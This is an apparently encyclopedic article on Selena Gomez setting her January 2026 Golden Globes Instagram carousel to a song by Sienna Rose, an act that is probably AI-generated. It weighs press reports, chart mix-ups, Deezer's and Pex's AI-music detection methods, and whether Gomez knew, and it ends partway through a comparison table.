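# Selena Gomez's use of a song by the AI singer Sienna Rose in January 2026

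## Sienna Rose before Gomez's post

In January 2026 the American actress and singer Selena Gomez posted pictures from the Golden Globes on Instagram and set them to "Where Your Warmth Begins", a song by an act named Sienna Rose. Within days listeners and music sites were arguing that Sienna Rose did not exist and that software had made the recordings. The post had already brought the act wider attention by the time the song disappeared from it.

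Gomez became famous as a teenager on the Disney Channel, had pop hits such as "Come & Get It", and stars in the television comedy *Only Murders in the Building*. Her Instagram account, one of the largest in the world, had more than 400 million followers. The 83rd Golden Globes, which honour film and television, took place on Sunday 11 January 2026. The Star's *Is your new favourite singer AI?* dates her post to the following day.

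People who called Sienna Rose an "AI artist" could mean that a machine made the music or that the singer does not exist. AI-generated music is a recording whose vocals and instruments come wholly or mostly from a generative model such as Suno or Udio, services that turn a written request into a finished song with vocals. The online music shop Bandcamp used a similar definition when it banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, as quoted in Headphonesty's *A Breakout Pop Artist Went Viral With 2.7 Million Fans* (2026). A human singer's recording does not meet that definition just because a producer cleaned up the mix with an AI tool.

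An AI persona is an artist identity (a name, a face, a biography) that represents no real person, however the music is produced. Spotify (2026) drew the same distinction when it announced a badge for such profiles, which it said was "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". Some creators disclose that their artists are AI personas. The Velvet Sundown, which appeared in June 2025 and released three albums in just over a month, now has a Spotify biography that describes a "synthetic music project", according to iMusician's *Sienna Rose and the Growing Conversation Around AI Artists*. The poet Telisha Jones publicly identifies herself as the creator of Xania Monet, a singer she made with Suno.

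Nobody had disclosed whether Sienna Rose was a real person or whether her songs were made with AI, so listeners had to guess. TechRadar's *We think it’s vitally important to be transparent with listeners* found that some thought she was a real woman using AI to make songs, but more thought she was AI-generated too.

### The act as listeners met it

The Spotify biography introduced an anonymous neo-soul singer. Neo-soul grew out of 1990s R&B and draws on older soul and jazz, with warm keyboards, unhurried drums and intimate vocals. The A.V. Club's *The hottest neo-soul artist on Spotify doesn’t exist* quotes the biography's description of a "tender, expressive, and deeply emotional" voice and songs "like quiet confessions wrapped in melody". Stereogum pointed out that the biography didn't mention AI.

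The profile also had a blue tick, according to VOI's *The Mystery of Sienna Rose*. At the time, the tick showed only that someone had claimed the page through Spotify's service for artists, though a casual visitor might have taken it as proof that Sienna Rose was a real person.

Sienna Rose's popularity came mainly from three songs. The biggest was "Into the Blue", released in September 2025, which had more than five million plays by mid-January. The others were "Safe With You" and "Where Your Warmth Begins", the one Gomez used. According to the track list in Album Blitz's *Sienna Rose*, "Where Your Warmth Begins" is the sixth of nine songs on the 2025 album *The Shape of Tenderness* and, at 3:09, the shortest. The album lasts just under half an hour, and eight of its nine songs are within 16 seconds of one another in length.

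TechRadar compared Sienna Rose's sound to that of Alicia Keys, Norah Jones and the British singer Olivia Dean. Some of Dean's listeners came across Sienna Rose without looking for her. The Star quotes a TikTok user named Destiny, who listened to Dean "all the time" and noticed that when her playlists finished, Spotify's recommendations continued with AI artists, which is how she discovered Sienna Rose. Someone who finds a song this way hears it between two others in the same style and may never open the artist's page.

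Those who did go looking found little outside the streaming services. The act had no concerts or interviews behind it, and no collaborators had spoken about working with her. Accounts of her social media contradict one another, probably because the pages kept changing:

- The A.V. Club, writing two days after Gomez's post, found no social media presence at all.
- The BBC, whose report The Star draws on, described an Instagram page that had formerly held a string of headshots in hazy light.
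- The Straits Times, the Singapore newspaper whose article The Star carried, checked the Instagram account and found it deactivated.
- Headphonesty remembered polished pictures with closed eyes and vintage microphones, but by the time it published, the photographs had gone and only short videos remained.
- iMusician, a music distributor, wrote later still and found an active account full of videos, with a social media trail that went back just two weeks.

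Two weeks is a short record for an act with millions of listeners. It means that most of the videos of Sienna Rose that people later argued over on TikTok and Instagram appeared after the post or only shortly before it. Before then, there was mainly a Spotify page, some still pictures and a great many songs.

### Releases and faces

Sources disagree on how many songs Sienna Rose released. Most outlets repeat the BBC's count of at least 45 tracks uploaded to streaming services between 28 September and 5 December 2025, or about one every day and a half. Consequence's *An AI Artist Has Three Songs in Spotify Viral 50* counted albums instead, and found ten between September and December. Other counts are lower or spread the same output over a longer period.

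| Source | Releases | Tracks | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBC, as given in The Star | no figure | at least 45 | 28 September to 5 December 2025 |
| Consequence | 10 albums | no figure | September to December 2025 |
| Headphonesty | 10 albums | over 45 | "roughly two years" |
| VOI | 2 singles, 3 EPs, 1 album | at least 45 | since September 2025 (releases); four months (tracks) |
| iMusician | 3 EPs, 1 album | 36 | mostly September to December 2025 |

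Deleted albums would explain most of the gap. Consequence reports that whoever runs the account removed older albums from Spotify, while copies stayed up on Tidal, a rival service. A reporter who counted what was still on Spotify in the second half of January would therefore have found a smaller catalogue than one who checked several services. This could be why VOI and iMusician found a single album where Consequence found ten, though neither VOI nor iMusician says which service it used.

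The word "album" is probably used loosely as well. Ten albums as long as *The Shape of Tenderness* would hold 90 tracks, twice the BBC's minimum of 45. Either the true number of tracks was well above 45, or several of the ten were EPs, shorter releases of perhaps four to six songs. The safer figure is at least 45 tracks in ten weeks.

According to Consequence, Sienna Rose was presented in September 2025 as a pale redhead with an acoustic guitar, and soon afterward as a brunette. The version that became popular was a Black woman singing R&B. After that success, the albums showing the two earlier women were deleted from Spotify. All of this happened within about four months.

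Headphonesty says that the makers erased the white guitarist because she "failed to gain traction". This is a reasonable guess and fits the order of events, but the people behind the account have not explained themselves, and the site cites no one who would know. By January the guitarist's albums were gone from Spotify, so a listener there would have had to search Tidal or read about her elsewhere to learn that Sienna Rose had once looked like someone else. iMusician still noticed that the face was not quite consistent across the remaining photographs and artwork. The pace of release and the changes of face both bear on whether the act is AI-generated, but there is stronger evidence from Deezer, a French streaming service that runs detection software on its catalogue.

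### When the act began

Sources disagree about when Sienna Rose debuted. VOI reports that the debut was a single, "Light on My Skin", released on 9 February 2024. The Star also dates the debut to 2024 and says Sienna Rose has faced accusations of being AI ever since. Another account starts with a six-song EP in September 2025, and Consequence says the first avatar appeared that month.

The report of an early single is hard to dismiss as a mistake because it gives a title and an exact day, and other details are consistent with it. iMusician writes that "most" of the 36 tracks came out between September and December 2025, so a few came out at other times, though some of those could be from January 2026. Headphonesty's odd claim of ten albums in two years would also make sense if the writer saw a 2024 date on the profile and counted from there, but the same article says elsewhere that the act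 released dozens of tracks in roughly two months.

The two dates can both be right if one song came out in February 2024 and many more followed from September 2025. It is much less certain that the 2024 single belongs to the same project. Uploaders or distributors enter the release dates shown on streaming pages, and streaming services sometimes file songs by two artists of the same name on one page. The Star's further claim that accusations of AI go back to 2024 has little support. The Star gives no example from that year, and Stereogum, writing in January 2026, traced the speculation to "last year", which is 2025.

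September 2025 is the relevant date for anything involving Gomez. "Into the Blue" came out that month, "Where Your Warmth Begins" is on an album from the same year, and none of the coverage describes an audience for Sienna Rose before that month.

### Monthly listeners, the Viral 50 and the Top 50

By the time reporters took an interest, the act had about 2.7 million monthly listeners on Spotify. Monthly listeners are the accounts that played an artist at least once in the last 28 days. Someone who plays "Into the Blue" every morning counts the same as someone who heard it once because a playlist ran out and Spotify chose the next song. Headphonesty's headline called the 2.7 million "fans", and The A.V. Club wrote that over two million people "count themselves fans", but the figure doesn't show how many listeners are fans. An act can have a very high count because recommendations bring one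 song each to many people.

Three of Rose's songs were on Spotify's Viral 50 – USA chart, but many people got the chart wrong. On 13 January, an X user with the display name Ahmed wrote that an AI artist had three songs "getting streamed in the Spotify top 50" and that Gomez had just posted one of them. Stereogum reproduced the message but named the chart correctly in its own text. So did Consequence, and Headphonesty printed a screenshot of the playlist with the three songs on it. The A.V. Club repeated "the Spotify top 50" as fact. The Star, TechRadar and iMusician wrote "Viral Top 50", which a reader could easily take for either chart.

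The Top 50 ranks songs by how many plays they get, while the Viral 50 is a separate chart that ranks songs whose plays and shares are rising fast. A song that goes from 1,000 plays a day to 50,000 in a week belongs on the Viral 50 but may not reach the Top 50, whereas one that holds steady at two million a day belongs in the Top 50 and may not appear on the Viral 50 at all.

Sienna Rose was far from the American Top 50. "Into the Blue" had five million plays worldwide between September and mid-January, or about 40,000 a day. A song typically needs several hundred thousand plays a day in the United States alone to enter that chart. Plays of "Into the Blue" were surely climbing, so the average understates its January figure, but even if half of them had come in the last two weeks, it would have had fewer than 200,000 a day worldwide.

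The mix-up also weakened some of the reasoning about the act. TechRadar found it suspicious that an artist "surpassing" Djo, A$AP Rocky and PinkPantheress in the Spotify charts had only 3,867 followers on TikTok. If the comparison comes from the Viral 50, the only Spotify chart the article names, it means that her songs were rising faster than theirs that week, not that more people were playing them. A small following is less strange for a rising act than for one that has overtaken established stars, though it is still strange for an act with millions of monthly listeners.

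Sienna Rose was not the first AI act on the Viral 50. Consequence describes the chart as a former launchpad for emerging artists that had lately become a home for AI, citing Breaking Rust, a country act whose "Walk My Walk" spent weeks there. Breaking Rust had also reached number one in November 2025 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart, which counts paid downloads. An AI act could therefore reach the Viral 50 and stay there without a post from Selena Gomez.

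## What Gomez shared, and whether it was promotion

The post was a carousel, a set of pictures that viewers swipe through. The A.V. Club, which called it a "photo dump", reported that it had 1.3 million likes. Instagram counts likes for a post as a whole, so nobody can tell how many of those people were responding to the song rather than the pictures. The coverage doesn't report how many people saw the post or how many of them had the sound on.

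Later articles got the details wrong. District Magazine wrote that Gomez "briefly shared a video" with the song, and The Lagos Review's *Is your new favourite singer even real* also says she deleted a video. According to Inquirer Plus, the post itself was removed.

Two articles mention a video, but this is probably a mistake. Both draw on the BBC's report, which FBC News ran in full as *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026), and the BBC described only a song in the background of an Instagram post. Instagram also doesn't allow music on carousels that contain videos, so Gomez would have had to publish a separate video with the same song, and none of the first reports mentions one.

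### How a song gets onto an Instagram post

Instagram has let users add music to carousels since August 2023. The singer Olivia Rodrigo introduced the feature with her new song, "bad idea right?", to help promote her album *Guts*, according to Lifehacker Australia's *Now You Can Add Music to Your Instagram Carousels* (2023).

To add a song to an Instagram post, a user selects the pictures, chooses a filter and taps "Add music". Instagram then offers suggested songs under "For you", a library to browse and a search bar. The user picks a song and chooses which part of it to play. *How to Add Music to Instagram Posts*, a guide from the video-editing company Kapwing, gives the default clip length as 30 seconds and the maximum as 90. Even a 90-second clip would have played less than half of "Where Your Warmth Begins".

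Instagram adds the song credit to a post automatically, so the user doesn't have to type the singer's name. The *Instagram Audio API*, technical documentation from Instagram's owner, Meta, shows that each song in the library already has a title and the artist's display name, usually with cover art. According to Plann, which makes a tool for scheduling posts, viewers see a small banner with a music icon, the song and the artist. Tapping it leads to other posts with the same audio.

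People looking at Gomez's pictures could therefore have seen the name "Sienna Rose" at the top of the post and reached other posts that used the song in a tap or two, even if Gomez wrote nothing about the singer.

Nobody has reported how Gomez, or whoever prepared the post, found the song. She may have searched for it by name, or Instagram may have suggested it. Some accounts choose songs mainly because other people are already using them, which doesn't require knowing anything about the singer. Hootsuite's *How to add music to Instagram post* recommends "trending audio" because it may help a post with Instagram's algorithm.

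### From the ceremony to the missing song

RTÉ's *In Pictures* (2026) published a gallery of the winners by Monday lunchtime in Ireland, after Sunday's ceremony in Beverly Hills. The Star took the date of Gomez's post, 12 January, from The Straits Times, so it may be the date in Singapore time.

Singapore is 16 hours ahead of Los Angeles. If the reporter used Singapore time, 12 January ran from 8 a.m. on Sunday to 8 a.m. on Monday in California. Asianet Newsable's *Golden Globes 2026* (2026), which covers the red carpet, is likewise time-stamped 9:24 a.m. on 12 January in India, which was 7:54 p.m. on Sunday in Los Angeles. Gomez could therefore have posted late on Sunday night or during Monday, since either could correctly be reported as 12 January, depending on the time zone used.

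The A.V. Club supports the same range. It wrote that Gomez had posted the pictures "two days ago", after the ceremony. The article has no visible date, but it describes that day's burst of attention to Sienna Rose on social media, so it probably dates from 13 or 14 January. That would put Gomez's post on the 11th or 12th.

On 13 January, Ahmed wrote on X from the account @big_business_ that Gomez had "just posted" the song. Others may have noticed before him, but his is the earliest dated message in the coverage that connects her post with an AI artist. The song was gone by 14 January.

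| Date (Los Angeles) | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday 11 January | Golden Globes ceremony | Documented; RTÉ |
| Night of 11 January, or 12 January | Gomez posts the carousel | Day reported by The Star; hour unknown |
| 13 January | @big_business_ points out the song | Dated message in Stereogum |
| 13 or 14 January | The song disappears from the post | Inferred from the message and the first reports of the removal |
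| By 14 January | News sites report that the song is gone | Stereogum and Consequence |

Going by these dates, the song was attached to the pictures for at most three days. It could have been removed before Ahmed's message, since he might have been describing something he saw earlier, but his words "just posted" make that less likely.

It is less clear who removed the song. Consequence wrote that "Gomez or her team" took it off "around the same time that questions surfaced" about the singer. New Hit Singles named only Gomez. The BBC wrote only that the song "was later removed". None of them quotes Gomez, a representative or Instagram about the removal, so attributing it to Gomez or her team is an inference.

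The mechanics are also slightly puzzling, because in January 2026 Instagram had no tool for changing the song on a published carousel. It introduced one, Replace Audio, that July. Tech Economy's *Instagram Launches ‘Replace Audio’ for Published Posts Without Losing Engagement* (2026) explains that users who wanted different music previously had to delete the post and upload it again, losing its likes and comments. Kata's *How to Change the Audio on Your Old Instagram Posts* (2026) describes the old procedure the same way.

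It might have been possible to remove a song without adding another. Even after the July update, Mendes (2026) wrote in *How to Change the Audio on an Instagram Post, Carousel, or Reel* only that some users might find a control for removing or muting the song, and that there might be no universal way to do it while keeping the post up.

If Gomez's account had no such control, someone must have deleted the carousel and reposted the pictures without music. That would explain why Inquirer Plus reported that the post had come down while other outlets reported that only the song had gone. But a new upload would have started from zero likes, and nobody reported that the count had dropped or the date had changed. The A.V. Club's figure of 1.3 million likes doesn't show whether the pictures were reposted, because the article doesn't mention the removal and may describe the post as it was before.

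The song could also have disappeared without anyone on Gomez's side removing it. Mendes notes that Instagram sometimes mutes a song on Reels, its short videos, when the licence changes, and she also mentions ordinary posts muted because of a copyright problem. But such a problem would have had to arise in the same few days that Gomez's choice of song revived the older doubts about Sienna Rose. It is more likely that someone with access to Gomez's account removed the song, though that doesn't establish what Gomez herself knew.

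### The claim that she shared it before the ceremony

The A.V. Club says Gomez's known post came after the Golden Globes ceremony, and The Star says the song accompanied pictures of the night. The post therefore doesn't fit some accounts that say Gomez helped make Sienna Rose popular "ahead of the Golden Globes".

Because 12 January in Singapore began on Sunday morning in California, the date in The Star would technically allow a post from the red carpet, a few hours before the first award. But it would be strange to describe such a post as building up an act ahead of the event.

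The phrase would make sense if Gomez had shared Sienna Rose's music before. No earlier share has been found, nor has a dated report that uses the phrase. The BBC, Stereogum and Consequence all wrote about Gomez and the song within a week of the ceremony, and each mentions a single post. An earlier post would have been worth reporting, because it would have shown that the choice was not a one-off.

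Gomez published a very similar carousel after the Golden Globes in January 2025, and anyone searching for the 2026 post could confuse the two. Panchal's *Selena Gomez Rounded Off Her Golden Globes Photo Dump* describes the earlier carousel, which showed her in a Prada dress and had a caption thanking the Golden Globes and the teams behind the film *Emilia Pérez* and *Only Murders in the Building*. She posted it eight months before Sienna Rose's run of releases began. The phrase "ahead of the Golden Globes" is most likely a loose description of the 2026 post, much like the description of the carousel as a video in some articles.

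### Payment, recommendation and background music

Whether Gomez promoted Sienna Rose depends on what "promote" means. It can mean advertising an act for money, recommending it to followers because you like it, or giving it publicity without intending to.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, defines an endorsement as an advertising, marketing or promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view or experience of someone other than the advertiser sponsoring it. A film star praising a watch in the watchmaker's commercial is an example. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning, which, as an FTC guide for businesses acknowledges, covers any expression of approval.

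An endorsement of this kind doesn't need a spoken or written opinion. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) discuss tags in social media posts, which may only link a brand's name to a picture. So the post could have been an endorsement even if Gomez wrote nothing about the singer. But it would also have to be an advertising message, and there is no sign of an advertiser behind it.

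The BBC looked most closely at the business side of the act. In a report in FBC News, it found that several Sienna Rose songs appeared to credit Broke, an American independent label with a record of turning viral artists into chart acts. Another label, Nostalgic Records, listed her on its website and called her "London-based". The BBC contacted both labels and had not heard back from Broke when it published. It did not report any payment to Gomez or any contact between her and either company.

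The same report estimated Sienna Rose's royalties at £2,000 a week, or roughly £100,000 a year. Even the yearly figure is probably well below what someone with 400 million followers could charge for one sponsored post. A label could have paid out of other income, and the press might not have heard about a private deal. But the other outlets don't report a payment either, and a sponsor would normally want the song to stay on the post for more than three days.

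There is also no evidence that Gomez recommended Sienna Rose. None of the coverage quotes Gomez saying or writing anything about her. The coverage doesn't give the carousel's caption, so it's possible that the caption mentioned Rose. But reporters were writing about Gomez sharing music by a singer who might not exist, so they would almost certainly have quoted a caption that named Rose.

Gomez openly praised other singers in another post that week. She shared a fan-made picture of herself, Miley Cyrus and Ariana Grande as the Powerpuff Girls, three cartoon superheroes. Her caption, according to *Selena Gomez celebrates Miley Cyrus and Ariana Grande with 'Powerpuff Girls' tribute* (Neira, 2026), was "So proud of my ladies I grew up with!" Readers could tell from the caption whom she admired and why, but with "Where Your Warmth Begins" they had only a clip and the automatic credit.

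The evidence supports the remaining explanation, that the song was a soundtrack for the pictures. Whoever chose it probably thought it sounded right with them, which implies some approval of the recording but not necessarily of the artist. Rodrigo's 2023 carousel was promotion, because she used the same Instagram feature to launch her own single and stood to gain if people played it. Gomez has no comparable connection to Sienna Rose.

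Some of the press used stronger language. The A.V. Club called the post a "casual co-sign", slang for one artist publicly vouching for another, and The Lagos Review called it a "brief endorsement". Free Malaysia Today's *Is singer Sienna Rose real or just really good code* (2026) was more careful, writing that Gomez had used one of Rose's tracks, "further amplifying her visibility". This claim about the post's effect could be true whatever Gomez intended.

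## The evidence that Sienna Rose is AI-generated

There is strong evidence that software made Sienna Rose's recordings. The evidence that no real woman is behind the name is weaker, because much of it is the failure to find such things as a concert or a former bandmate. The coverage often treated the two claims as one. TechRadar, for instance, took Deezer's finding as confirmation that her "entire existence" was an AI product, though Deezer's software had examined only the recordings.

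### The traces that generators leave

Deezer's software doesn't judge whether lyrics are bland or a voice sounds artificial. It picks up marks that AI generators leave in the sound.

Many music generators first compose a song as a string of codes, which is much more compact than the finished audio. A decoder then expands the codes into a waveform, the 44,100 or 48,000 numbers per second that make up a digital recording. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, the Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) tried to recognise the decoder's output, whatever the style of the music.

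They and a colleague later explained why this works in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). A typical decoder lengthens the signal in steps. At each step it inserts zeros between the existing values and smooths over the gaps with a short filter. For example, to make a signal with 1,000 values per second eight times longer, the decoder puts seven zeros after each value, which gives 8,000 values per second. As a side effect, the zeros copy the signal's frequency spectrum (how much energy it has at each frequency) every 1,000 hertz. Signals inside a generator usually have a strong constant component, which shows up as a peak at 0 hertz. Copies of that peak appear at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz.

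If a signal has *f* values per second and one step makes it *k* times longer, peaks fall at *n* × *f* for every whole number *n* from 0 to *k*/2. The smoothing filter is often only three to seven values long, which is too short to remove all the peaks, and the next step copies those that remain. Encodec, an open-source decoder, has four steps that lengthen the signal 8, 5, 4 and 2 times, or 320 times altogether. The same rule gives 161 peaks for that total.

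The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design and not on the music it learned from. To check this, the Deezer team trained one decoder four times, using three different music collections and, for one collection, two random starting points. The peaks stayed in the same places. A soul ballad and a metal song from the same generator should therefore carry the same pattern, and finding it takes little computation:

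1. Compute the spectrum of many short slices of the song and average them. Over several minutes the notes blur into a smooth slope, while the peaks stay where they are.
2. Subtract the slope, so that only the narrow peaks remain.
3. Keep the band between 5,000 and 16,000 hertz. Most of the melody lies below it, and mp3 compression leaves little of use above it.
4. Give each frequency a weight, learned from known AI and human songs, and add up the result. A high total means that the song matches a generator's pattern.

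*MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI music detectors, takes the spectrum of the spectrum. This turns evenly spaced ripples into clean spikes, which makes the pattern easier to see.

Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues (2025) say in *AI-Music Detection*, the page that accompanies their code, that the detector running on Deezer has several layers beyond the published method and that its results can differ significantly from that method's. The error rates in the papers are therefore only a guide to how far to trust a tag on a Sienna Rose album.

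### How often the detector is wrong

Afchar and colleagues trained a detector on 25,000 human-made tracks and near-copies of them, made by passing each track through nine versions of AI decoders. Each copy had the same notes, singer and file quality as the original, and differed only in the traces left by the decoder. This prevented the detector from relying on other differences, such as genre. If most of the AI songs in a training set are pop and most of the human ones classical, a detector can score well by recognising classical music. On songs it had not trained on, Afchar and colleagues' detector was right 99.8% of the time.

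The peak-finding method did about as well on commercial generators. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* reports that it detected every song from Suno v3.5 and wrongly flagged only 0.03% of the human tracks. It also detected almost every song from two older versions of Suno that were not in its training data. But it detected only 39.83% of songs from a version of Udio that was not in its training data, perhaps because Udio had changed its decoder between versions.

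The method also works on newer generators, as long as the detector is trained on examples from them. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026), Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, two of them from Deezer, tested it on Suno v5 and found that it separated AI songs from human ones almost perfectly. When they sped the songs up or slowed them down, which moves every peak, it missed nearly all the AI ones. They built a version that recognises the pattern even after it has moved, but it also needs retraining for each new generator.

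Nearly all of these errors are AI songs that the detector misses. In tests by Afchar and colleagues, shifting the pitch by up to two semitones cut the detection of Encodec tracks to about 1%, but the same detector still recognised more than 99% of human tracks as human, whatever the researchers did to the audio. It labels a track "real" by default when it finds no pattern, so a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Deezer claims, and Headphonesty repeats, that its detector catches 100% of the music from tools like Suno and Udio. That is therefore believable for unaltered songs from versions the detector has trained on, but not for every song.

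Deezer said in November 2025 that 34% of its new music was AI-generated, according to Stereogum. If the live tool catches nearly all of it and wrongly flags 0.7% of human tracks, the worst rate in those tests, then out of 10,000 new tracks it would flag roughly 3,400 AI tracks and 46 human ones. About one in 70 flagged tracks would be human. The tool is even less likely to wrongly flag several albums by one act, unless something unusual about how the act records causes the same error every time.

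A positive result shows that an AI decoder made the sound, but it doesn't show who wrote the song or whether anyone sang an earlier version. The "AI" examples in the first study were recordings of human musicians that had gone through an AI decoder, so a detector trained this way would also flag a real woman's singing if she had fed it through a generator to produce the finished track. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no answer can be unfair to such hybrid works, and they want people to treat detection scores as one signal among several.

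### What Deezer said about Sienna Rose

Reporters got different answers about how much of the catalogue Deezer had flagged.

| Reported by | Date in January 2026 | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling Stone, as quoted in Stereogum | by the 14th | "many" albums and songs |
| Stereogum, checking Deezer itself | by the 14th | tag visible on one album |
| BBC, as reported in The Star | 17th | many albums and songs |
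| TechRadar | after the BBC report | "the majority" of albums |
| Headphonesty, with a screenshot | after the 14th | all albums |

TechRadar also wrote that Deezer had flagged "all of her content", but Deezer had told TechRadar only that "the majority of Sienna Rose's albums" were "detected and clearly tagged".

"Many" and "the majority" are compatible, but one tagged album is hard to reconcile with either. Most likely, Deezer detected the tracks before it displayed the tags. It could have known about most of the albums on 14 January and added the notices over the following days, which would fit the screenshot in Headphonesty. Geo News' *Who's Sienna Rose?* lists four records from September to December 2025: *Velvet Embrace*, an eight-track release that it doesn't name, *The Shape of Tenderness* and *Honey on the Moon*. If those were the only ones on Deezer, "the majority" would mean at least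 three.

The tag also applies to a whole album rather than to individual songs. It reads "This album includes tracks detected as AI-generated", so one such track could be enough. Stereogum saw it on *Honey on the Moon*, which also features Let Babylon Burn, a Norwegian reggae act whose biography mentions "AI-enhanced creativity". In principle, that act's contribution alone could have triggered the tag. An album without a tag might still contain AI tracks that the software missed. Deezer's statements didn't list individual songs, so they don't establish that it had flagged "Where Your Warmth Begins", the one Gomez used.

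Pex, a company that helps rights holders find copies of their music online, did test that song. It ran five Sienna Rose tracks through its own detector. Handy (2026), in *Our AI Song Detector confirms Sienna Rose is AI-generated music*, reported that the detector classified all five, including "Into the Blue" and "Where Your Warmth Begins", as AI-made, most likely with Suno. The post advertises the detector and gives no error rates or scores, and Pex didn't report testing any human soul songs for comparison. The result is still some evidence, because it agrees with Deezer's and covers the song in question. But if both companies' detectors rely on similar traces, they could make the same mistake.

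According to 404 Media, Suno and Udio both put inaudible watermarks in the music they generate, which may allow a better check. If these songs came from Suno, the company could presumably confirm it, but none of the coverage mentions anyone asking.

### The hiss that listeners heard

Many listeners heard a faint hiss behind the music, which they regarded as typical of Suno and Udio. iMusician mentions the hiss alongside Deezer's results, as if one confirmed the other.

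Deezer's method finds small, narrow peaks at fixed frequencies, which stand out only after a computer has averaged the whole song, whereas listeners can hear a hiss for themselves. The two may have a common cause, since *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* links the peaks to a hissing noise in music. But tape and cheap microphones hiss too, and a human producer might add hiss on purpose to get "the analogue texture of 1960s soul" that the act's publicity advertised. The other complaints are weaker still. Headphonesty described drum patterns that looped with "mechanical precision", but drum machines do the same on plenty of human records.

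### The woman in the videos

The act's Spotify biography presented the singer as anonymous, but by the second half of January accounts in her name were showing her face. One TikTok video, captioned "just had to address this", had 2.3 million views when TechRadar wrote about it. In another clip, or perhaps the same one, the woman answered the rumours with "I feel real". iMusician found that this clip had disappeared from Instagram, though a news account had reposted it. Other posts included an acoustic performance, a supposed childhood photo and a caption about possibly touring in 2026.

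Viewers soon found faults in the pictures:

- In one video, a painting on the wall changes while the woman moves in front of it.
- The writing on a jersey dress makes no sense.
- Her mouth often opens without forming the words of the song, and her body sometimes moves unnaturally.
- A clip from a podcast shows a host with a vacant expression and wandering eyes. The podcast has no name, and TechRadar didn't recognise the host.

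The painting is the best evidence, because a camera filming a real wall doesn't record that. Image generators often garble writing, although real clothes sometimes have nonsense printed on them. The mouth movements are weak evidence on their own, since many real singers mime badly.

Together, the faults make it very likely that someone generated or altered the videos. It is less certain who did so. TechRadar described the accounts only as "claiming to be her", and a stranger could have set them up to profit from a popular song. iMusician assumed that the act ran them. If it did, the videos are evidence against Rose being real, because a real singer who wanted to prove she existed could have filmed herself singing.

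Some TikTok users claimed that the makers had taken footage of real people from the internet and laid Sienna Rose's appearance over it. One user claimed to have found the original woman. iMusician treated these claims as unverified. If they are true, some of the videos show a real woman, but nothing connects her to the songs.

Like the videos, Sienna Rose's lack of a past suggests that she is AI-generated. LaineyGossip asked where her early performances were, whom she had opened for, and why nobody had come forward to say they knew her. The lack of concerts and interviews was weak evidence in January 2026, because someone who records at home might have had neither by the time a song became popular. It is harder to explain why no acquaintances had come forward, since even a singer with no career would have had classmates, neighbours and relatives, and millions of people had heard the voice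 or seen the face by then.

### Labels and names behind the act

Somebody uploads the songs and collects the royalties, even if Sienna Rose doesn't exist. The best leads to that person's identity are Broke and Nostalgic Records, the two labels the BBC contacted.

Broke's website doesn't list Sienna Rose, according to Eastern Eye, but it does list Haven, an act that got into trouble in 2025 for releasing its song "I Run" with a copy of the British singer Jorja Smith's voice. After the song was taken down, Haven re-recorded it with a human singer and reached the UK Top 10. Broke has therefore represented at least one act that used an AI voice, which makes it a little more plausible that it would represent another. But this doesn't show that Broke created Sienna Rose or knew how her songs were made. Broke often takes on acts that have already gone viral, so it may have got involved only after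 her songs became popular.

The Nostalgic Records page is weak evidence that Sienna Rose is a real person. It describes her as "London-based" and "a storyteller of the heart", but the second phrase also appears in a promotional text for the act that Geo News quotes. The label was probably repeating publicity copy, which anyone could have written. A reporter could check only the claim that she is based in London, and nobody has reported finding her there.

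According to Geo News, the tabloid The Sun believed that the person behind Let Babylon Burn had also created Sienna Rose. The album they share fits this theory, although artists who feature on each other's records are usually different people. Geo News also repeats a man's name from the British press but gives no further details about him. The article isn't careful. It puts Sienna Rose's earnings at £2,000 a day, while the BBC's estimate is £2,000 a week. Neither the name nor the link to Let Babylon Burn has been confirmed.

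### Could there still be a real singer?

The BBC thought that Sienna Rose was probably not real, but allowed that she might be a human singer who wanted to stay private.

Sienna Rose is very unlikely to be a shy woman who recorded the songs in the ordinary way. Both Deezer and Pex would have to be wrong about her, and human recordings rarely set off a detector like Deezer's. The face in the act's pictures has also changed. A private singer might well hide behind invented pictures, but she would have less reason to keep changing who they showed.

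A woman could also be writing the songs, and perhaps singing rough versions of them, then using a generator to produce the finished recordings. The detectors can't rule this out. Telisha Jones made the AI singer Xania Monet with Suno and gave television interviews about it. LaineyGossip suggests that the backlash against Jones, from the singer Kehlani among others, may have persuaded whoever runs Sienna Rose to keep quiet. That would explain the silence even if someone creative was involved.

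But a hidden songwriter wouldn't make Sienna Rose a real person. Xania Monet is fictional even though Jones is real, and Sienna Rose would be too, unless her songwriter was also the woman the biography describes. The BBC's possibility would hold in a meaningful sense only if the voice or the life story belonged to a real person. A live performance or an unprocessed vocal recording would have been strong evidence of that, and a singer whom the press was calling fake had good reason to provide one. In September 2026, RouteNote (2026) still knew of no widely verified performer who had come forward as the voice.

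## Whether Gomez knew the singer was AI

Neither Gomez nor her representatives are known to have commented publicly on Sienna Rose. The January reports don't quote a statement from them, nor does a May 2026 article about the episode in the online magazine Air Mail. Consequence, TechRadar, Stereogum and The A.V. Club don't mention asking her for one.

Several writers guessed at whether Gomez knew that the singer was AI. Consequence wrote that one of the tracks was "seemingly fooling Selena Gomez", but the line under its headline dropped the "seemingly". TechRadar wrote that the music "managed to fool" her. The A.V. Club also assumed that she didn't know, adding "it seems". IBTimes UK's *Is Sienna Rose an AI Singer?* implied that Gomez had heard the doubts, saying that notable people had engaged with the music "regardless of the doubts". It gave no evidence for this, and it wrongly called her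 post an Instagram story. The A.V. Club's only evidence was the song's presence on the post. Writers at the other three also knew that the song or, according to TechRadar, the whole post had later been taken down.

### Explanations that fit the removal

At least four explanations are possible, and some of them overlap. If an assistant chose the song, for example, the assistant may not have known the singer was AI either.

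| Explanation | What it predicts | How it fits the known facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gomez did not know | The song goes once the doubts reach her | Fits |
| Someone on her team chose the song | Gomez shows no earlier interest in the act | Fits; no earlier share has turned up |
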